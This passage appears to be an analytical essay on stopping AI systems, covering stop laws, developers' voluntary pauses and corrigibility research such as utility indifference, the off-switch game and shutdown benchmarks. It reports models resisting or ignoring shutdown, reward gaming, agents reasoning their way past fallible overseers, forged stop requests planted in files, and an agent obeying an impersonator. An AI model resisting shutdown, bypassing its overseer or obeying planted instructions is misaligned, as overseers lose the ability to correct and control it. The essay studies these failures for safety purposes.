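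Using language models to code the incidents adds further uncertainty. The two models agreed in 80% of cases on what had stopped the system, but in only 60% on whether a stop had been feasible. In 273 of the 972 incidents without a stop, they disagreed about whether one had been available or merely possible, so the figure of 340 is uncertain. Perez also rechecked 24 cases on which the models had agreed, deliberately picking hard ones, and changed the coding of five. The main finding still looks sound, because fixed rules settled most remaining disagreements against the article's thesis. Resolving those the other way would raise the share of incidents without a stop to 86%.

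The split between legal and technical gaps is much less reliable. Perez instructed the models to treat harms from AI-generated content spread through platforms as legal gaps, on the grounds that the law mainly lacked a duty to take the content down. Both models cited that rule in 249 of the 506 legal gaps. If those gaps were classed as technical, as someone might do who thinks the main obstacle is that platforms can't reliably detect deepfakes, the legal share would drop from 80% to about 41%. Perez acknowledges that the result depends heavily on this choice.

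Stops were more common for agents (32%) than for systems that assist a decision (23%) or other tools (18%). People may be warier of autonomous machines, or those machines may cause more obvious trouble, but the study's data don't show which explanation is right.

### What the law requires

Perez found binding stop requirements in seven of forty instruments: the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two Chinese measures, two Korean acts and Vietnam's AI law. The count somewhat understates how much the law covers. Thirteen of the forty are US state laws on companion chatbots, and nine are technical standards or company commitments. Excluding those, the count is seven of 18. The survey also omits laws on older activities that now involve AI, such as vehicle codes, under which regulators can already take driverless cars off the road.

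Even so, only three of the seven cover stopping a running system. Vietnam's law divides the work most clearly. Developers and providers must act after a serious incident, and the authorities can require a suspension. In Korea, the head of any central government agency can require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life, but nobody is specifically responsible for doing so. Each may therefore leave it to the others, as can happen when an alert goes to 30 engineers.

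Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The provider must build the button, and the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority (Article 26(2)). Most instruments require less. But Perez points out that the Act doesn't specify what evidence justifies a stop, and no public authority can order anyone to press the button. The deployer must suspend use when it has reason to think the system presents a risk, so the duty depends on the judgement of an organisation that may badly want to keep the system running.

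The Act, as adopted in 2024, applied Article 14 to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. An agent that converts a customer table probably wouldn't count as high-risk, so its engineer would depend on whatever authority the company grants.

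### Developers as overseers of their own models

An AI developer deciding whether to halt its own model faces the engineer's problem on a larger scale. It loses revenue and time if it stops, while much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on others. If its rivals carry on, its pause may prevent only a fraction *q* of the loss, and its threshold becomes *C*/(*C* + *sqL*). With the earlier numbers and *q* at 20%, the threshold rises from 17% to 50%. For a developer that cared about the whole loss, it would rise from 1% to about 5%.

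In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, arguing that a careful developer that stops alone lets less careful ones set the pace of development. Version 3.4 of its policy, which Perez examined, still commits it to delay development in two of three scenarios about its competitors. In November, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, cited the February decision in calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company".

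The company's argument is sound if *q* is low. But *q* is hard to measure, and a company that profits from continuing has a strong incentive to guess low. If every developer reasons this way, none stops, though all might prefer a general pause. The critics are also right that a promise is most useful when keeping it hurts. It is unclear whether this promise would have held, since a company under enough pressure can rewrite its own policy, as Anthropic did.

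Developers sometimes stop themselves. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model after it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. OpenAI deserves credit for accepting a real setback, although the gap was short because it released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Holding back a release is also easier than halting a model that a company's own staff already rely on. In August, when it couldn't rule out that a model called Astra had reached OpenAI's highest level of cyber risk, the company paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security rules and moved the model into isolated test environments, but Perez notes that development continued.

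On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. No incident had prompted this, and smaller-scale research continued. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Six weeks of security work could still be worthwhile. The decision shows that the company will accept some delay without a rule forcing it to. It is weaker evidence of what Anthropic would do if a rival were about to overtake it, because the company chose when to delay and for how long.

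Outsiders also hear about such pauses only when the developer chooses to tell them. In August Anthropic disclosed that it had rolled back part of a model's training in February after finding that the model was gaming its rewards. It also disclosed that it had frozen some of its training environments in April. Perez notes that it had announced neither at the time. If developers published such cases promptly, outsiders would have some idea of how readily they stop.

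### Giving someone the power, and a reason to use it

California's rule for oil refineries, adopted after the 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond plant, is a good model for **named authority**. As Perez describes it, any employee may recommend a shutdown because of a hazard, and the qualified operator in charge of the unit may order one. For the coding agent, anyone at the company could ask for a pause, and the duty engineer could impose it without waiting for a manager's approval. A manager who wants to overrule the engineer should have to do so in writing, under their own name, which might have made the research leaders in Mylius's scenario hesitate.

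When more people have the power to stop a system, more people can misuse that power. One British rail operator recorded 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms in 2018, which caused over 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each. Impersonators can also stop AI agents. In a case that Perez cites, a stranger changed his display name to match the owner's, and the agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights. A company should check who is giving a stop command, using a method that takes seconds and doesn't rely on the agent's judgement.

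**Protection for good-faith false stops** lowers the threshold directly. If the company absorbs nine tenths of the cost of an honest mistake, the engineer's share of *C* falls from $10,000 to $1,000 and the threshold drops from 17% to about 2%. If the engineer bears none of it, the threshold is zero, and the slightest doubt is enough to stop a healthy run. London's railway byelaws sensibly penalise only people who use an emergency system "without reasonable cause". A company could likewise judge a stop by whether the engineer had a reason at the time, whatever the logs showed afterwards. Managers must also apply this rule when they set bonuses, or nobody will believe it.

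Existing legal protection covers less than this. Perez reports that California and Connecticut forbid frontier AI developers from retaliating against safety staff who report a catastrophic danger. These laws protect reporting, so they wouldn't help an engineer at an ordinary company who pauses a database job. US workplace law lets employees refuse work that they reasonably believe could kill or seriously injure them, but an agent can keep running after an employee refuses to work.

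An **outside power to order a halt** would help most where developers are waiting for one another, because an order that covers them all brings *q* close to 1. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US House in July 2026, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order developers to restrict or shut down a system after a defined incident. Amodei has also called for government power to block risky training runs. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". The worry is that large companies will shape the rules to hold back smaller ones. A law could limit that risk by covering only developers above set levels of both computing power and revenue, as the bill does.

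An outside authority also has skewed incentives. If it takes all the blame for a disaster but bears only 5% of the losses from a needless halt, it will order a halt once the chance of disaster reaches about one in 2,000, far below the 1% threshold that would be best overall. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government halted deepwater drilling for six months. A court blocked this because the order treated every rig as being as dangerous as the one that had failed, but the government issued a second order with the same effect. Perez cites research finding that deepwater permits fell by about 71% and that two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

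For that reason, Perez would require each emergency order to identify the activity to be stopped, give reasons, expire soon unless renewed, and be open to prompt review. The Kill Switch bill provides for review by letting a company ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and get an answer within five days, while the halt stays in force. But the bill sets no time limit on an order and no conditions for resuming. It also depends on the government knowing enough to act, so it would work best alongside the right to evidence that Perez proposes.

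## What corrigibility research assumes about the overseer

An order to halt protects people only if the agent obeys it. Corrigibility research is about how to build an agent that will, and it began by assuming a very attentive overseer. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined someone in a room with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the "slightest hint of defection". The worry was that the AI would seize the explosives or the person. The scenario assumes that this person will notice the hint and can act on it without first contacting a manager.

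Much of the later work changes the agent while keeping the same assumptions about the overseer. The results are useful, but they don't cover most of the ways an overseer can fail.

### What a corrigible agent does

The standard definition of corrigibility comes from *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015). An agent pursuing almost any goal will achieve more of it if it stays on and its goals don't change, so it has a reason to resist or deceive people who might switch it off or alter it, even without a built-in fear of death. For example, the coding agent can't finish converting the customer table if someone shuts it down.

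A corrigible agent has to meet four requirements. The table sets them beside the four classes of loss scenario.

| A corrigible agent | Scenario it helps with |
|---|---|
| tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts to alter it or turn it off | Class 4: the pause arrives and the agent carries on |
| does not try to manipulate or deceive its programmers | Class 2: the agent's reports mislead the engineer |
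| repairs broken safety measures, or at least reports them | Class 3: the pause button no longer reaches the agent |
| preserves people's ability to correct it as it changes itself or creates other agents | Class 4: the agent stops, but programs it started do not |

None of these helps with class 1, where the engineer has good information and still makes the wrong decision. Suppose the coding agent meets all four requirements and deletes the wrong records by mistake. The log shows the deletions, but the engineer, two hundred prompts into the shift, clicks "allow". Even a perfectly obedient agent keeps going if nobody tells it to stop. It will also obey a pause that comes too late, a needless pause in the middle of a batch, and an order to resume before anyone has fixed the fault.

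Class 2 is only partly covered, because the second requirement rules out lying but not honest errors, such as mistaking the live database for a test copy.

Barrett and colleagues distinguish active loss of control, in which an AI undermines its overseers, from passive loss of control, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight. Corrigibility is mainly a defence against the active kind. Barrett and colleagues deliberately leave alignment, the question of whether an AI's goals match what people want, out of their STPA framework. An analyst therefore needs both corrigibility research and STPA.

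### Making an agent indifferent to its off switch

Most of the mathematics deals with a narrower puzzle, the shutdown problem. In the version by Soares and colleagues, an agent takes one action, people either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent takes a final action. The programmers have one utility function for ordinary work, *U*<sub>N</sub>, and another that rewards shutting down, *U*<sub>S</sub>. They want to combine the two so that the agent shuts down when told to, neither prevents people from pressing the button nor causes them to press it, builds only successors that also obey, and otherwise does its job.

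A fixed reward for shutting down doesn't work. If the reward is too low, the agent will use resources to keep people away from the shutdown button. If it is too high, the agent will try to get them to press it, perhaps by doing something alarming.

Armstrong's technique, utility indifference, adjusts the reward so that the agent expects the same utility either way. If people press the button, the agent receives *U*<sub>S</sub> plus a correction that depends on its first action *a*:

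*f*(*a*) = E[*U*<sub>N</sub> | not pressed; *a*] − E[*U*<sub>S</sub> | pressed; *a*]

If the agent expects a utility of 100 from carrying on and 5 from shutting down, the correction adds 95 to shutting down, which makes the two equal. The agent then has no reason to spend effort on changing how likely the shutdown button is to be pressed.

Soares and colleagues found two faults in fully compensating an agent for a shutdown. One is that the agent has no incentive to make the shutdown work well. In their example, an agent running a construction project writes software for its heavy machinery, and won't accept even slight inconvenience to make the machinery halt when someone presses the button. A coding agent built this way would have no reason to connect its overnight clean-up job to the engineer's pause button.

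The other fault is that the agent acts as if pressing the button after a bad outcome prevented that outcome. Suppose the agent gets 10 if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Watching the coin is worth 5. But if the agent builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the formula values the plan at 10. By the same reasoning, the agent has an incentive to remove any mechanism that would stop it after an outcome it regards as good. This is a serious defect in an agent with mistaken goals, because such an outcome may be a disaster for the engineer.

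*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) describes a later version, causal indifference, in which the agent prepares for a shutdown order but ignores any influence it could have on whether the order comes. The agent now has a reason to keep its subordinate programs ready for shutdown, but it still has no reason to inform the human properly.

Interruptions can also cause problems during training. Perez summarises a 2016 finding by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong that an agent that learns from rewards can learn from repeated interruptions to avoid or seek them, and that designers can make only some learning algorithms "safely interruptible". If engineers pause a trainee agent whenever it touches the billing table, and paused runs receive less reward, the agent may learn to work on billing when nobody is watching.

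Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) explain in *The Off-Switch Game* that certain methods learn the same behaviour with interruptions as without them, given some limits on how often people interrupt. This protects the agent from picking up bad habits from an engineer who pauses it too often. The agent also doesn't treat a pause as a sign that it was doing something wrong.

### Usefulness and the wish to stay on

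In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) used three theorems to show that the difficulty is not limited to one badly designed formula. Thornley starts with a working button under human control and asks what kind of agent would leave it that way. The theorems assume fairly mild conditions, such as the agent having consistent preferences and thinking at least one step ahead.

Under the first theorem, an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent a press, and one that prefers a press will try to cause it. The second theorem suggests that useful agents will usually have one of these preferences. Thornley imagines an agent that discovers zero to five facts in either a short run or a long one. To be useful, it must prefer more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. Of the 36 possible pairs of a short run and a long run, the agent can then lack a preference in at most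 six. For example, if it has no preference between three facts in a short run and four in a long one, it must prefer five in a long run to three in a short one.

The third theorem shows that an agent willing to give up something now for more later will, in some cases, also give up something now to influence whether the button is pressed later. The more patient the agent is, the more it will give up. People want agents to be patient and to tell good results from bad ones, but these same properties give agents a reason to influence the button.

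*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. Such an agent would rather find five facts than four in a short run, but has no preference between a short run and a long one, so it has little reason to try to prolong its run. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) pursues this with a reward that penalises agents for repeatedly choosing runs of the same length. In simple grid games, agents trained this way came close to the best possible scores for choosing evenly between lengths and for making good use of the time they had.

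Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects to what an agent gives up by being neutral about how long it runs. In one of these games the agent can collect more coins by extending its run, but a neutral agent will still take the short run half the time, however many coins it misses. A coding agent with the same indifference might be as likely to end its run early as to do the extra work that finishes the table [H-3]. Cullen and colleagues recognise the problem. How much it matters depends on how often agents would otherwise resist shutdown. In controlled experiments some current models have resisted or ignored shutdown, at rates that vary widely between models and settings.

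Thorstad's other objection, which bears more directly on the overseer, is that Thornley's first theorem describes what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to stop. Thorstad's example is a dog that would rather eat something foul it finds on a walk, but drops it when told to. Likewise, a request to shut down is evidence that continuing may do great harm, so an agent that cares about the outcome should change its preference.

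A stop is evidence that a command is dangerous, but the strength of that evidence depends on how well the overseer distinguishes dangerous commands from safe ones. The overseer at the permission prompts catches 13.6% of dangerous commands and stops 3% of safe ones, so a stop multiplies the odds of danger by only about 4.5 (0.136/0.03). Dangerous commands are so rare that most of this overseer's stops are still false, and an agent that obeyed stops only because they were evidence of danger could reasonably conclude that any given one was a mistake. If an overseer stopped 83% of dangerous commands and 0.4% of safe ones, a stop would multiply the odds by about 200.

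Thorstad is considering emphatic warnings about catastrophe. People would seldom give such warnings by accident, so the argument works better for them than for everyday pauses.

### The off-switch game with a poor overseer

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modeled this idea as a game. Their agent is designed to pursue what the human wants but is uncertain what that is. It can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the agent off. A rational human allows good actions and stops bad ones, so the human's decision gives the agent useful information, and waiting is never worse for the agent than acting at once or switching itself off.

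Suppose the coding agent is considering deleting a group of records. With probability 0.6 they are leftovers, and deleting them is worth +10. With probability 0.4 they belong to real customers, and deleting them is worth −20.

- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Asking a perfect overseer is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

Now let the overseer stop a fraction *f* of good actions and miss a fraction *m* of bad ones. Asking is then worth

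0.6 × 10 × (1 − *f*) − 0.4 × 20 × *m* = 6(1 − *f*) − 8*m*

The error rates from the permission prompts, *f* = 0.03 and *m* = 0.864, can illustrate the effect of a poor overseer. They are only an illustration, since they come from different groups of people and nobody measured them on decisions like this one. At these rates, asking is worth 5.82 − 6.91, or about −1.1, so the agent does better to switch itself off. Even letting a coin toss decide is slightly better than asking, at −1. With the same false-stop rate, asking beats switching off only if the overseer catches more than about 27% of the bad actions.

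An agent that switches itself off because it lacks a good overseer is a nuisance but does no great harm. A confident agent is more worrying. The table keeps the same payoffs and varies the agent's estimate of the chance that the records are leftovers. The last row uses the rates of the automated check described earlier.

| Overseer | Agent switches itself off | Agent asks | Agent acts without asking |
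|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Never | Whenever it is uncertain | Never |
| Misses 86.4%, wrongly stops 3% | Below 64% | 64% to 90% | Above 90% |
| Misses 17%, wrongly stops 0.4% | Below 25% | 25% to 99.8% | Above 99.8% |

An agent that is 95% sure would bypass the first of the two fallible overseers, even though it wants only what is good for the company. If that confidence is accurate, bypassing this overseer is the right choice on average, because they would block more value than they would save. A company therefore can't treat an agent's deference as a fixed property of the model. At least for agents of this kind, a better overseer also makes the agent more willing to ask.

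Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did allow for human error, but of a mild sort. In their formula, the person allows an action of value *U* with probability

1/(1 + e<sup>−*U*/*β*</sup>)

where a larger *β* means a more erratic person. Mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise, and even the most erratic person allows a harmful action no more than half the time. The testers approved clearly dangerous commands about six times in seven, so no value of *β* describes them.

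The general result is still helpful. If the agent's belief about an action's value is a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², its incentive to ask is

Δ = *σ*² × E[*π*′] − |*μ*| × Pr(*C*)

Here *π*′ is how much more likely the person becomes to allow an action as the action's value rises, and Pr(*C*) is the chance that the person overrules the agent's best guess. Asking helps when the agent is uncertain and the person's answers track the action's value. For an engineer who allows everything, *π*′ is zero, and asking cannot improve on the agent's best guess.

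### Should an agent obey an overseer who is often wrong?

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that an agent sometimes shouldn't let a person switch it off. They give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give the toddler an off switch. In 2017, Smitha Milli and colleagues argued more generally that when people give imperfect orders, an agent that works out what they want can serve them better than one that follows every order to the letter.

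Ryan Carey showed in 2018 that the case for deference can fail when the agent starts from a mistaken model. Suppose a programmer's error makes the coding agent 99% sure that any record without an address is a leftover, when the true figure is 60%. The agent calculates that deleting these records at once is worth 9.7, when it is really worth −2. With the error-prone engineer from the table on duty, it deletes them without asking. People most need the off switch when the agent's beliefs are wrong, but an agent that is wrong and confident sees the least reason to leave the switch alone. *The Veto Variable* (2026) identifies the same two weak points in this kind of deference, an irrational human and an overconfident agent.

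Even an agent helping a perfectly rational human will sometimes do best to avoid shutdown, because the two may know different things. Garber and colleagues found this in a version of the game in which each side sees only part of the situation. Suppose the agent is about to delete a database labelled "production" and has verified that it is really an old copy. The engineer sees only the label and would sensibly stop the deletion, so the agent has a reason to bypass the engineer. But an agent that had mistaken the live database for a copy would reason in the same way, and the engineer can't tell from the outside which agent is right.

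For an agent like the coding agent, the better policy is to obey the stop and argue afterwards, because a well-designed pause does little harm and nobody can yet verify that an agent's confidence deserves trust. The company can also remove the dangerous option. If the database accepts irreversible deletions only with a person's approval, the agent must either ask or give up, whatever it believes about the engineer. This keeps the agent from acting alone but doesn't improve the engineer's answers.

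### What the person has to do

Carey and Everitt are unusual in including the overseer's role in their definition. They call a way of behaving "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions. Let *H* = 0 mean that the human requests shutdown, let *S* = 0 mean that the agent and any agents it has created have shut down, and let *U* be the value of the outcome to the human.

- **Obedience:** P(*S* = 0 | do(*H* = 0)) = 1. If someone were to request shutdown, for whatever reason, it would certainly happen.
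- **Vigilance:** the human requests shutdown whenever E[*U* | *I*] < E[*U*<sub>*S*=0</sub> | *I*], where *I* is the information the human has. In words, the person asks for a stop whenever carrying on looks worse than stopping.
- **Caution:** E[*U*<sub>*S*=0</sub>] ≥ 0. Shutting the agent down leaves the human, on average, no worse off than some acceptable baseline.

Together, these conditions guarantee that the agent does no harm on average compared with the baseline. Whenever carrying on looks worse than stopping, the person asks the agent to stop, and it does. Otherwise, carrying on is at least as good as stopping, and caution ensures that stopping is acceptable.

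"Vigilance" here means never missing a necessary stop, which has little to do with the psychologists' use of the term for staying alert. It permits any number of false stops, so an engineer who stops every run after one second is perfectly vigilant. Caution resembles the requirement that the coding agent can halt without leaving the table half converted. Carey and Everitt include caution to prevent an agent from avoiding shutdown by making itself so indispensable that no sensible person would switch it off.

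The definition also requires the agent's behaviour to *ensure* the person's vigilance with probability one. Instructability therefore depends on both the agent and the person. The same agent could qualify with one engineer and fail with another, or pass at the start of a shift and fail after 50 prompts. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that this requires constant supervision, which is impractical in some settings. Even a fully obedient agent would not meet the definition if the person overseeing it missed six dangerous commands in seven.

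It has a weakness because vigilance depends on the information the person has. Suppose a reassuring report is right in 19 runs out of 20, and in the other run the agent is deleting live records. With the same payoffs, letting the run continue is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 8.5, so a vigilant engineer lets it continue. The company then loses the records in one run in 20, even though all three conditions are met. The guarantee is about the average outcome, but an STPA analyst looks at the worst case and would list that run as a missed pause caused by bad feedback.

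Carey and Everitt compare this with an agent that shuts down whenever it should, even if the engineer never presses the button. They call this property shutdown alignment, but their definition also allows a chatbot that manipulates its user, works out what the user really values, and then does the opposite of what the user says. If the user later wants simply to be obeyed, the chatbot will interfere.

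Carey and Everitt offer a method that would produce an instructable agent, but it needs an accurate account of what the human values. They acknowledge that designers who had such an account could build an agent to pursue those values directly, and would have much less need for instructions.

Developers can make the same assumption about people in practice. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that its models couldn't covertly cause severe harm. The argument assumed that oversight of AI systems was at least as strong as oversight of human employees. One objection is that nobody had demonstrated this, or specified who would review the work, how fast they could step in, or how a kill switch would operate.

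### An agent that helps its overseer

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, takes a broader view of corrigibility, in which an agent also helps its overseer notice mistakes, stay informed and remain able to act. According to *The Veto Variable*, Christiano hopes that rewarding deference and penalising shutdown avoidance during training will make corrigibility a stable state that an agent tends to return to.

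This would address failures that obedience can't. For class 2, the agent would volunteer before the deletion that the command can't be undone and that it has not confirmed which database it is using. For class 1, it might notice that the engineer has approved 40 prompts in four minutes and hold the next irreversible one until a colleague has reviewed it. When told to resume, it could also point out that nobody has replayed the fault.

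However, such a warning makes a stop more likely, and the formal versions of the shutdown problem require that the agent not try to cause one. Thorstad drops that requirement because an agent may well encourage shutdown if its actions would lead to catastrophe. Soares and colleagues had a good reason for including it, though, because an agent that gains from a stop may do damage to provoke one. A sensible middle course is to reward the agent for accurate reports while ensuring it gains nothing from either decision the engineer might make.

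Two proposals instead give the agent a reason to want shutdown. Perez describes one by Vincent Conitzer, in which the agent's main goal is for someone to switch it off. A weak agent can't bring that about, so it does useful work, which is its second goal. An agent capable of defeating its containment would use that ability to shut itself down. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024) defends a similar idea as a tripwire for dangerous capabilities, and argues that the risk of such an agent manipulating people into stopping it isn't so serious.

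Either design would stop an agent when no overseer had thought to, but only if the agent were strong enough to reach its own switch. The coding agent could not, so it would go on deleting the wrong table. If an agent does try to provoke a shutdown, an overseer who misses small faults makes things worse, because the agent then has to cause larger ones. Conitzer's guarantee also assumes that developers would stop building stronger AI once a system had shut itself down, and Perez points out that no engineer can promise this.

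An agent that keeps its overseer informed could also end up deciding what the overseer believes, even without bad intent. An agent that is sure it is working on a test copy might leave out a warning about the production label because it thinks the warning would only confuse the engineer. The requirement not to deceive doesn't rule this out, and Carey and Everitt admit that their own definition leaves room for other kinds of influence. An agent could do something of great benefit while persuading people to give it more computing power. In Google DeepMind's own tests, cited in the external review, current models could sway a substantial share of people's decisions without detection.

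But an agent that flags every small doubt brings back the problems of too many prompts and too many false stops.

These worries are reasons not to let the agent choose what to report. The company can decide in advance what each report must include (the database, the table, the number of rows, and whether a backup covers them) and check each item against a log that the agent can't edit. The agent should still be free to add other concerns, because nobody can foresee every problem. Ordinary software can protect against the tired engineer by counting approvals per minute and holding the next irreversible command if there are too many. That is safer than asking the agent to judge whether the engineer is still paying attention, because an agent that can tell when a person has stopped reading also knows when it could get a harmful command approved.

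### Whose order is it?

Some researchers would give the stop command absolute priority. As Perez reports, Alessio Benavoli and colleagues proved that no ordinary scale of rewards and penalties can make disobeying a shutdown command always wrong. If the penalty for disobedience is 1,000 points, a job worth 2,000 outweighs it, so the penalty would have to be infinitely larger than any reward. The designer instead has to rank obeying the command above every other goal.

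A strict ranking is much easier to state and test than a trade-off, but it also gives the overseer's mistakes absolute priority. The agent will stop a healthy conversion in the middle of a batch as promptly as a dangerous one. Benavoli and colleagues say their solution works only if the surrounding infrastructure can bring the system to a safe state.

Deferring to an overseer is riskier still if the agent can't tell who is giving the order. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to people with legitimate authority, from a submissive one, which obeys anyone. The agent that shut itself down and handed over its administrator rights to a stranger who had changed their display name was submissive. Perez notes that it had inferred ownership mostly from that name and the tone of the conversation.

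Telling an agent to be more suspicious can also make it ignore genuine stop requests. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) compared how models responded to genuine stop requests and to forged ones planted in files they were reading, when they couldn't verify either. On one set of tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to comply with only 4% of the genuine requests but obeyed 26 of the 32 forgeries. Fable 5 obeyed just one forgery but failed to comply with 23% of the genuine requests. DeepSeek V4 Pro did tolerably on both, failing to comply with about 7% of the genuine requests and obeying five forgeries, so the trade-off isn't inevitable, but most models were clearly better at one than at the other.

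When the models could check a digital signature on the request, six of the seven complied with genuine requests more often on those tasks, and Fable 5 complied with all of them. The signature may not explain the whole increase, because these runs also named a trusted operator and reminded the model that it could check. The forgeries came from runs without the check, so they don't show how many it would have caught. Some models verified a request and still carried on, often to finish the job.

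For the coding agent, the software behind the pause button can add the signature, so an engineer woken at three in the morning doesn't have to type anything. The amount of proof required should depend on the command. A forged pause between batches wastes a few minutes, so the company can accept pauses from almost any member of staff. Orders to resume, delete files or transfer permissions should get a second check, even if it takes a minute longer, because a forged one could be ruinous. Someone also has to plan for lost or expired keys, because the only person on duty may not have a valid one, and the agent would correctly reject their commands.

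It is safer still for the program that runs the model to do the check. Perez points out that a model's output has no effect until that program carries it out. The program can verify who pressed the button and then revoke the agent's database password, however the model interprets the request. The agent's willingness to stop still matters for an orderly finish, such as completing a batch or releasing a lock, but the engineer no longer depends on it to keep the agent out of the database.
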